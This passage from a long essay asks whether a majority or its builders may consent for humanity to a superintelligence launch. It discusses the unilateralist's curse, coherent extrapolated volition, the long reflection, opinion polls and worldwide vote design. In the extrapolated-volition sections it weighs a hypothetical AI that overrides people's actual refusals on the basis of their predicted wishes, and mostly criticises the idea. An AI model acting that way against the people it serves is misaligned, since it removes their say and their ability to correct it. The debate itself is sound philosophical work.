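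People offered compensation get no say in the decision, but they are promised that they won't bear its harms alone. After an injection, it might be impossible to tell whether the haze caused a particular drought. A no-fault scheme would avoid this problem by paying people for their losses without having to establish who caused them. Wong, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu argue in a 2014 paper, whose abstract appears in CO₂-removal News, that the difficulties of compensation look less serious, and less peculiar to geoengineering, when seen as part of the wider problem of climate change. Compensation can't help anyone the project kills, though it can help a farmer who has lost a crop.

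### A veto against death

One could argue that nobody needs everyone's permission to change the weather, but that each person may forbid others to risk her life. Varelius's principle supports this distinction, since few interests are greater than staying alive. Someone who loses a fifth of her rainfall can dig wells or plant different crops, and other people can help her, but she cannot adapt to being killed.

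The line between the two is not sharp, because weather also kills people. An injection that weakened a monsoon could cause a famine, but more people might die in heatwaves without the injection. Probability also matters. A farmer who is certain to lose half her harvest has a stronger complaint than someone who faces a one in a billion risk of death. A veto over every risk of death would let anyone forbid driving, but a veto over substantial risks, such as the 10 per cent chance of extinction that some AI researchers estimate, is much more plausible.

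But anyone who blocks solar geoengineering by refusing consent leaves others in dangerous heat. Those people may also have their lives at stake, like those who would die waiting for a superintelligence.

It then matters who created the danger. If a rich country with high emissions vetoes an injection that a poor, hot country needs, it is hard to see why its refusal should settle the matter, since it helped create the danger the poor country would still face. A person who refuses to let an AI company risk her life has usually done nothing to make anyone ill, so her veto is harder to override, even if some sick people die as a result.

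### The unilateralist's curse

A veto is one way to keep a single actor from deciding for everyone. Without a restraint of this kind, the actor who decides is likely to be the most mistaken one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even when everyone means well.

Suppose that ten governments can each start an injection, that all of them care only about the common good, and that an injection would in fact do harm, with a value of −1. Each government makes its own estimate, which differs from the true value by a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It acts if its estimate is above zero. A government therefore goes wrong only if its error is greater than 1, and for normally distributed errors the probability of this is

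p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The probability that at least one of the ten goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82.

Each government has a 16 per cent chance of favouring the injection, but the chance that it goes ahead is 82 per cent.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
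| 1 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 29 per cent |
| 4 | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent |
| 20 | 97 per cent |

The same calculation shows the risk of giving each government a veto. If the injection would do good, with a value of +1, and any of the ten governments could block it, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one would do so by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

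Their general remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the bias disappears. One way is to share evidence and arguments before anyone decides. This may be impossible if the actors do not know who the others are, or if the information is dangerous. Even after sharing, people often still disagree.

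Another way is for each actor to discount its own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that if she wins, she probably valued the item too highly, so she bids less. A government should likewise ask what an injection is probably worth if every other government has looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which projects are as likely to be good as bad, and their values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With four actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. For a project whose true value is −1, this threshold cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

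The third way is to keep one's opinion but leave the decision to others, or, as they put it, to "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides would cut the ten actors' risk of a mistaken action from 82 per cent to 16 per cent. A majority vote would cut it to about 0.2 per cent if their errors were independent. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

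If the actors vote, someone has to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to carry out the project, but they acknowledge that this would exclude the millions of people the project would affect, as well as anyone who could have developed the ability but thought the project a bad idea. A vote among the companies able to build a superintelligence would likewise exclude the wider public and any developers who stayed away because of the danger.

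The remedies can also prevent good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* admits that history does not clearly favour conformity, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. The paper suggests that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, such as Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. The paper also suggests that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so some recklessness was good for them.

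A leaked document or a plague of rabbits does limited damage, so a society can tolerate many such mistakes for the sake of an occasional act like Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, but it cannot tolerate even one mistake that causes extinction.

Armstrong (2016) thinks, in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, that the curse does little harm where institutions catch mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if she suspects side effects, because years of trials will follow. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI falls into all three categories.

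Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The first is that the actors' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers and have similar commercial reasons for optimism. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful launch would fall to 16 per cent, and a vote among them would not reduce it further. The second is that everyone is estimating the same value, but a successionist and a parent who wants her children to inherit the Earth may agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to launch. Telling the successionist that he has probably made the largest error will not persuade him to hold back, because he does not think he has made one. If he ought to hold back, it is because the parent and her children would bear the risk.

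## Building an AI to do what humanity would want

A small group able to build a superintelligence might try to avoid taking sides between the successionist and the parent. It could build a system that works out what humanity as a whole would want after thinking about the matter far more than anyone has yet, and then acts on the answer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). If it worked, its builders could say they had left the choice of a future to humanity.

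### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and he wants a superintelligence to act on people's volitions instead of their present decisions.

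The system would start from everyone now alive. It would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had matured further in the company of others. A person's wish to be better can change the prediction a great deal. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. The system would not count the killing among the things Fred would want, because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it.

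Some of these predictions would be less reliable than others, so Yudkowsky proposes three measures: "spread" (how unpredictable a person's volition is), "muddle" (how far it contradicts itself) and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is today). The greater any of these is, the less the system should do based on the prediction.

Next, the system looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with those. Coherence depends on how strong and settled a wish is, as well as on how many people hold it. Yudkowsky thinks a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent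 of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI has good reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecakes but little reason to fill everybody's life with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

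These rules are only a starting point. If people would on reflection prefer different rules, the AI should rewrite itself, and if they would prefer no such system, it should switch itself off.

### Why count everyone

Yudkowsky's first reason is that the programmers have no special right to humanity's future. He calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious, technically brilliant and sincerely afraid of making a mistake. He would advise them to include the whole world and look for what people would want if they knew more, rather than build in their own values. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it.

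His second reason is that people should have no motive to fight over the design. If factions expect whoever builds the AI to give it their own values, each faction has a reason to seize the project. Arbital compares the factions to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his own figure into an AI, but both might let the AI find the answer by experiment. This kind of agreement is easiest to reach before anyone has seen the result.

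Yudkowsky also wants to leave room for moral progress. People once thought slavery normal but now find it appalling, and their descendants may be just as appalled by something people do today. This supports extrapolating people's wishes more than it supports counting everybody's.

The first reason seems sound, but the second is weaker. A commenter on Arbital's account points out that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Equal weight may reassure people who have no power over AI, while giving those who have it a motive to break the agreement.

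### If 70 per cent would favour a successor

Suppose the system extrapolates the wishes of eight billion people and finds that 70 per cent would favour handing the future to a successor AI, while 30 per cent, or 2.4 billion people, would not.

If the system acts only on near-agreement, say 90 per cent, it will not build the successor. But it must still decide how to respond if some of the other 5.6 billion people start building one themselves. Standing aside would in practice give the future to whoever builds fastest. Yudkowsky's lower bar for prevention suggests that the system should stop them, at least if the successor would endanger people who object. The system might find near-agreement on a narrower point, such as that nobody should die for a successor against their will, and permit only successors that meet this condition. The successionists could fairly complain that a minority had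 vetoed their plan, but they could raise the matter again in a century.

The result also depends on how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose the system multiplies the number of people on each side by the average strength of their wishes. The minority then outweighs the majority if its members care more than about 2.3 times as much (70/30). People who would lose their lives or their children's future might well care that much, but so might fanatics. The builders would also have to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

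If the system follows the majority, the successor goes ahead. But the 70 per cent are idealised people. Suppose only 10 per cent of real people favour a successor today, and that all of them still would on reflection. The system would then be overruling 90 per cent of humanity because it predicts that two thirds of them would change their minds.

Yudkowsky admits that his system might not prevent something like simple majority rule, which he does not want. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent or to let anyone create sentient beings and torture them. A correspondent who found this disturbing wanted individual rights that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky replied that a programmer who wrote such rights into the system would be taking over the world, and that if he tried to list ten rights he would get at least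 three wrong. His modesty is attractive, but leaving out a right to life is also a choice, and it exposes the minority to a mistake that could get them killed.

The third option is to divide the universe between humans and the successor, with the superintelligence enforcing the border so that neither side has to trust the other. Arbital suggests that the sides might bargain in a kind of parliament, a model it takes from Bostrom, in which each group can use its limited influence on whatever matters most to it. For example, successionists might bargain for distant galaxies and parents for the Earth.

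The bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. In one version, a random person becomes dictator. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives terrible power to anyone who genuinely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, and everyone else would create heaven. For the other 99 per cent, the expected value of failed talks is

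0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 per cent could demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to build the system.

Division also fails to satisfy anyone who thinks no successor should exist anywhere, though that is an external preference, which Dworkin would not count. Of the three options, division on fair terms probably does the most for both sides. If fair division is not possible, acting only when nearly everyone agrees at least keeps the minority alive and leaves the question open.

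### Whether hypothetical consent binds anyone

Suppose a woman hears the case for a successor AI and says no. The system predicts that she would say yes if she knew more and thought longer. The builders might claim that she has therefore consented in the way that matters.

Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of claim in *Taking Rights Seriously*. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

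A defender of extrapolation could answer that Dworkin's owner would have agreed only out of ignorance, whereas the woman would agree because she had learned something. This difference matters if the question is what is good for her, but a prediction that she would agree is still not consent. Even if an expert could prove that ten years of studying art would lead the owner to despise his painting and give it away, the expert would have no right to take it today.

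Dworkin thought that hypothetical agreement can still draw attention to a good argument. Suppose poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, and the player who is winning refuses to start again. The others may say he would have agreed to a fresh deal if they had discussed it beforehand. They mean that a fresh deal is so obviously fair that only someone about to win would object, not that he made a promise. Likewise, if the woman would accept a successor on reflection, she would presumably have reasons, and the builders should tell her what they are so that she can judge them for herself.

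Hypothetical consent has more force when the person cannot answer, as with an unconscious patient, and when it draws on values she already holds. But the woman here can answer, and her extrapolated self may have values she would not recognise as her own.

The builders could draw a different argument from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger still has a duty to obey. Because it was wrong to refuse, his refusal is void, and he has the same duty as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this "normative consent". It depends only on what the passenger ought to have said, not on what he would have said under better conditions.

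For this to bind the woman, it would have to be wrong of her to refuse. That might be so if the AI would only stop an asteroid, at no risk to anyone. Yudkowsky sometimes describes his own proposal in similar terms, as "emergency first aid" for civilisation. It is much harder to see why it would be wrong to refuse a successor that may kill her and her children. Besides, a person's duty to obey orders does not permit others to do whatever they like to that person. A bride who jilts her fiancé at the altar may treat him badly, but her refusal still counts, and nobody may marry her to him. Estlund also warns against inferring that someone who knows best is entitled to rule. The builders would be making that inference if they declared the woman's refusal void because their AI understood the matter better.

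Yudkowsky claims less than these arguments would allow. He holds that a human helping another should accept "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" as final, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. He would allow an AI to go further, assuming it lacks these faults. But he denies that the result would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his own opinion if the result conflicted with it. On this account, the system might be justified in acting against the woman's wishes, but she would not wrong anyone by trying to stop it.

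His further answer is that if people would on reflection insist on a real say, the system should predict this and give them one. But then whether the woman gets a say depends on what her extrapolated self and everyone else's would want. If those selves would trust the machine, the real woman cannot insist on being asked.

### What the builders still decide

Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". As part of it, the builders must choose how far to extrapolate and in what order. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay arguing that humans are not ready to build powerful AI, points out that the order in which someone learns facts could change her conclusions. Someone who reads Western philosophy first may understand Eastern philosophy differently from someone who starts with Eastern philosophy.

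Suppose three reasonable methods give estimates that 70, 55 and 40 per cent of people would favour a successor. Under majority rule, whoever chooses the method decides whether the successor is approved. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try up to three designs if the early results are unacceptable. He calculates that this gives them 1.6 bits of influence, the information in a choice among three equally likely options. He would call it gerrymandering if they searched many designs for one that suited them. But in this example, the builders could decide the outcome by choosing among only three methods.

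The builders also choose whom to count. Arbital would include small children and uncontacted tribes, because ignoring powerless living people would be unfair. It would leave out the dead, partly because they cannot protest or withdraw their support. It would also leave out animals, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. The living could still decide to protect animals or to give weight to what the dead would have wanted. If the system counted the dead equally from the start, they could easily reverse a 70 per cent majority among the living, because they outnumber the living by more than ten to one. The commenter who doubted the value of equal weight imagined people arguing for several other rules, such as counting future generations or giving more weight to those who have more influence now. The builders have no neutral way to choose among these rules.

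The launch date matters for the same reason, since a system launched in fifty years would start from different people. Arbital advises against making this anyone's first superintelligence and suggests starting with a more limited AI to deal with the most immediate dangers. Whenever the launch comes, the builders must decide without knowing whether people would have agreed to it. Only a running superintelligence could work that out, and by then everyone has already borne some of the risk.

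The builders could check the answer before letting the system act on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and say only yes or no. A check might catch a disastrous error, but it also gives someone power over the result. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such a system, look at the future it proposes, and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky expects something about any good future to horrify people today, so the judge would have to tell moral progress from a malfunction.

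Arbital also describes a check by everyone who contributed to the project. The system would extrapolate the contributors' wishes separately, weighted by how much each had contributed, and let them reject humanity's answer if they found it too horrible. After a rejection, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. This could protect future minds from a cruel majority. But if the main contributors were successionists who thought human rule a moral catastrophe, they could use the same check to reject a human future.

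### The long reflection

People could also do the thinking themselves before they build such a system. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have both supported this idea, called the "long reflection". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute: a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill has suggested that it might last a million years.

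In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes a future in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. People would reach the conclusions themselves, so nobody would have to trust a machine to predict them. The people now alive would still not have consented, because their distant descendants would do most of the thinking. Those descendants could at least argue with one another and change their minds.

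Robin Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) argues that enforcing such a delay would be far harder than its supporters think. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks any body able to do it would be a "world government". He also fears that the delay might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to admire it, and if ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

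Ord replied in a comment on Dai's essay that this attacks a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, and people could keep inventing safer things in the meantime. He imagines morality continuing to improve through the same untidy mixture of philosophy, politics and religion that has improved it over the past three thousand years, and is wary of giving that mixture a formal structure. In *The Precipice* he had already said he would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

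Ord's narrower version avoids much of Hanson's objection, since a ban on superintelligence does not require freezing fashion, family life or most technology. The ban still needs an authority that can inspect laboratories and stop a determined government, perhaps for thousands of years. Whoever decides which technologies are radical could abuse that power or refuse to give it up. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a related objection, that making humanity safe would require the decisions the reflection was supposed to postpone. A permanent world police force, for example, would be hard to undo.

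In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai doubts that more time would be enough. He lists human faults that reflection might not cure, including a hunger for status and overconfidence about philosophy and strategy. He does not think humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected them, since misplaced confidence might otherwise lead it to stop reflecting too early. Ord accepts much of this but would still deal with the most urgent dangers first. Neither explains what would be owed to the people who die during the delay, who would probably include everyone now alive if it lasted thousands of years.

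### Keeping options open

MacAskill's recent work tries to avoid fixing either a final goal or a single route to it. *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series, looks beyond preventing extinction to making the future go well, and lists collective decision-making and space governance among the things to work on. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence although almost nobody has said what should come after it. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. The version published by Forethought, a research organisation, treats the long reflection as one form viatopia might take.

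*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, reports that MacAskill rejects utopianism because philosophers' ideal societies soon come to look dreadful. He also thinks merely fixing obvious problems one at a time could miss a threat to humanity's existence. He would rather ask how widely people share power, who should hold it, and when they should make the largest decisions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writers on the far future, including MacAskill, pay too little attention to institutions, and that choosing good ones may matter more than imagining the best outcome. But MacAskill's questions are largely about institutions, so the two views seem closer than this criticism suggests.

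They differ more from Ord, who meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence, whereas MacAskill asks what society should look like afterwards. If a company has already launched a superintelligence without asking anybody, a fair process for later decisions may limit how much control people lose over their future, but it cannot supply the consent missing at the launch.

MacAskill compares the process he envisions to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make later decisions but not what they would decide. *Why viatopia is important* describes his related proposal for a global convention that could extend its own term whenever its members found more questions to consider. Such a convention would be easier to start, because nobody would have to agree in advance to ten thousand years of reflection. Repeated extensions could also produce Hanson's endless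 delay, unless someone other than the delegates could end the convention.

In the American example, though, 55 men met in secret in Philadelphia in 1787. Congress had asked for changes to the existing system, but they designed a new one. They could not impose it, and sent it to elected state conventions, where opponents had a real chance of defeating it. Even then, a minority of the population decided for the rest, because women and enslaved people had no vote.

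## A worldwide vote on superintelligence

A worldwide vote on launching a superintelligence could include the kinds of people the American founders left out. Häggström comes close to demanding one. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He had already written in 2025 that getting it would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk, and he thought the world had neither. He would want this consent even for a launch that killed nobody, because he expects advanced AI to transform work and every other part of society.

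A campaign with a similar aim began in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, and by July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

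Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition better than the public one, since even a safe superintelligence would have to wait for public support. The scientific condition would also prevent a majority from authorising a launch that most scientists still thought dangerous, which people could knowingly do if majority consent were the only requirement. Häggström calls majority consent the least he would ask for, and he also wants developers to show in advance that the risk is small.

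The statement doesn't define public buy-in. It leaves open who would ask the public, which public they would ask, and how large a share would have to agree.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls, mostly in the United States, have come closest to measuring public buy-in. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It first told them that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. It classed 64 per cent as "not bought in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent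 would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent would let companies develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible.

The institute campaigns for a ban and has made too much of these results. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts undecided respondents as opponents. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that no AI developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did", but the institute had surveyed 2,000 people in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

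Later polls found similar worries but less support for stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30 per cent of American adults said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said companies should slow down. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

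The Quinnipiac figures show how much the result of a vote depends on the options offered. If everyone chose the option closest to their first choice, slowing down would beat stopping by 66 per cent to 30 in a two-way vote, and the current pace by 77 to 19. If the only options were stopping or carrying on, the 47 per cent who wanted to slow down would decide the result.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that asked more directly about risk. Half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Häggström had guessed that the average person would refuse a 1 per cent risk, and about half of these people did. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, Bostrom's kind of calculation would make this an excellent bet for practically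 anyone. The people who refused it either valued something other than years of life or did not believe the offer.

In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If catastrophe again means universal death, the delay would prevent 360 million expected deaths. But about 620 million people would die in those ten years. If a successful superintelligence would have saved them all, the majority chose the option with more expected deaths. They may doubt that AI could end death, or they may care about humanity's survival as well as the number of deaths.

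Bostrom's models also imply that older people should be more willing to support a launch, since they have less to lose. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older than supporters. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. Neither result is much evidence that people vote according to how many years they have left.

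None of these polls asked whether people would accept a successor AI. The closest question was in the institute's poll, where 65 per cent called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six per cent said the same of potential human extinction, while 23 per cent called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. A few of that 23 per cent may be successionists, but many more probably misread the double negative.

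### What a poll cannot establish

A good poll can estimate how a population would answer a question, but it cannot supply consent, because people outside the sample have agreed to nothing and people in it had no reason to think their answers would authorise anything. Answering a poll also requires little thought. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who expected their answers to decide something might think harder about them.

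Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) asked about AI in general, and 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. An AI company could quote that figure and a campaigner could quote the 64 per cent who do not support superhuman AI, and both would be reporting public opinion accurately.

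Who chooses to take part can make a larger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power was about 50 per cent. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. A voluntary online ballot on superintelligence would probably attract the people with the strongest opinions.

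### Who would vote

A common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this is harder to apply than it sounds, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who votes. Suppose a country votes against damming a river. If only people affected by the actual result were entitled to vote, farmers downstream in the next country would have had no say, even though they would have lost their water if the dam had been approved. Goodin concluded that a vote should include everyone whom any possible result might affect.

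This is impractical for ordinary decisions, since it would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything. It suits superintelligence much better, because a launch might kill anyone. Goodin also considered second-best arrangements, such as making voters compensate the outsiders they harm, but nobody could compensate outsiders after extinction.

A worldwide vote could approve superintelligence with the support of only a minority of the people at risk. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people are under 18. If only adults may vote and 60 per cent of them approve, the yes votes come from 42 per cent of the people alive. If a third of adults don't vote and 60 per cent of the rest approve, the figure is 28 per cent.

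Older teenagers could vote for themselves, as they do at 16 in Austria. Parents could cast extra votes for younger children, as the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986. Parents already decide about their children's operations, though the law limits this power. American rules on medical research, for instance, generally let parents enter a child in a seriously risky trial only if the child might benefit directly. Under that rule, a parent could vote for a launch in good faith if the risk were low enough that even a child would gain on average. But if the risk is falling, the child has time to wait for a safer launch, while a parent who is ill may not. Parents would have to cast their children's votes separately from their own, and some would find this very hard.

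Future people cannot vote, though the result may determine whether they exist at all. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who speaks for them by advising public bodies but cannot overrule those bodies. A similar official could publish an opinion before a vote on superintelligence. Giving that official votes to cast would be risky, because somebody would have to decide which future beings the votes represent. If they represent future humans, they might outweigh the votes of everyone alive and block any launch that could end the species. If they also represent the digital minds a successor AI might create, successionists could win overwhelmingly because of votes cast for beings who do not exist.

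Governments could vote instead of individuals, which would be much easier to organise. But the smallest two thirds of the United Nations' members contain only about 8 per cent of the world's people, so a large majority of states could represent very few people. Weighting votes by population would give India and China together more than a third of the total, and the Chinese government would cast its share without having won a free election. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. A worldwide vote could likewise require majorities of both people and states, so that neither a few large countries nor many small ones could approve a launch alone. It would still depend on honest ballots in countries that do not hold them now.

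### What voters would need to know

Voters would need some idea of the risk, but experts disagree about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If the catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would range from fewer than 800,000 to nearly eight billion.

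One solution would be to ask people for the highest risk they would accept, as Aaronson did with his Faust parameter, and permit a launch only if its risk is below the level that a majority accepts. If the rest of the world answered like the Australians in Noetel's survey, the limit would be about 1 per cent under simple majority rule and lower under a stricter rule. An independent body would then have to certify that a particular system met the limit. Nobody can do that reliably today, so this kind of vote would still depend on the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

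The ballot should also say whether people may change their minds. A vote to begin development can be withdrawn while the system is still in the laboratory, but a vote to launch cannot be withdrawn after the launch. A no is different, because supporters can ask for another vote next year. They need to win only once. Suppose the chance of a yes in any one vote is 10 per cent and the votes are independent. Over twenty votes, the chance of at least one yes is

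1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88.

Sweden's constitution has a safeguard against this: parliament can normally amend it only by approving the same change twice, with an election in between. If a launch needed two successive approvals, twenty votes would allow ten attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the chance of any succeeding would fall to about 10 per cent. The delay between votes would also give people time to learn from their first decision.

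### Whether a majority may stake other people's lives

Suppose all these problems had solutions, even for children, and 60 per cent of eight billion people approved a launch with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. The expected death toll would be 800 million, including 320 million of the 3.2 billion people who had not agreed to the launch. The assumed risk is similar to some prominent estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent.

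| Share in favour | People who have not agreed | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | 400 million |
| 60 per cent | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
| 75 per cent | 2 billion | 200 million |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | 80 million |
| 99 per cent | 80 million | 8 million |

A higher threshold reduces the number of people whose lives others risk without their agreement, but even at 99 per cent that number would be about the population of Germany.

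The best case for majority rule starts from the fact that people disagree but have to live with one decision. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that a majority vote respects people by giving each person's opinion the same weight. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. If 40 per cent of people could block a launch, the rule would favour waiting. A dying supporter of the launch could reasonably object that her vote counted for less than that of a healthy neighbour who opposed it.

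Waiting is the only one of the two options that people can later reverse, even if she does not live to see them do so. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, but it doesn't explain why any majority may decide.

Locke thought a majority could bind a minority because everyone had first agreed to form a single community. The world's people have never made such an agreement. A Peruvian farmer has not joined a political community with the shareholders of an American company, and merely counting their votes together with hers does not obviously give those votes authority over her life.

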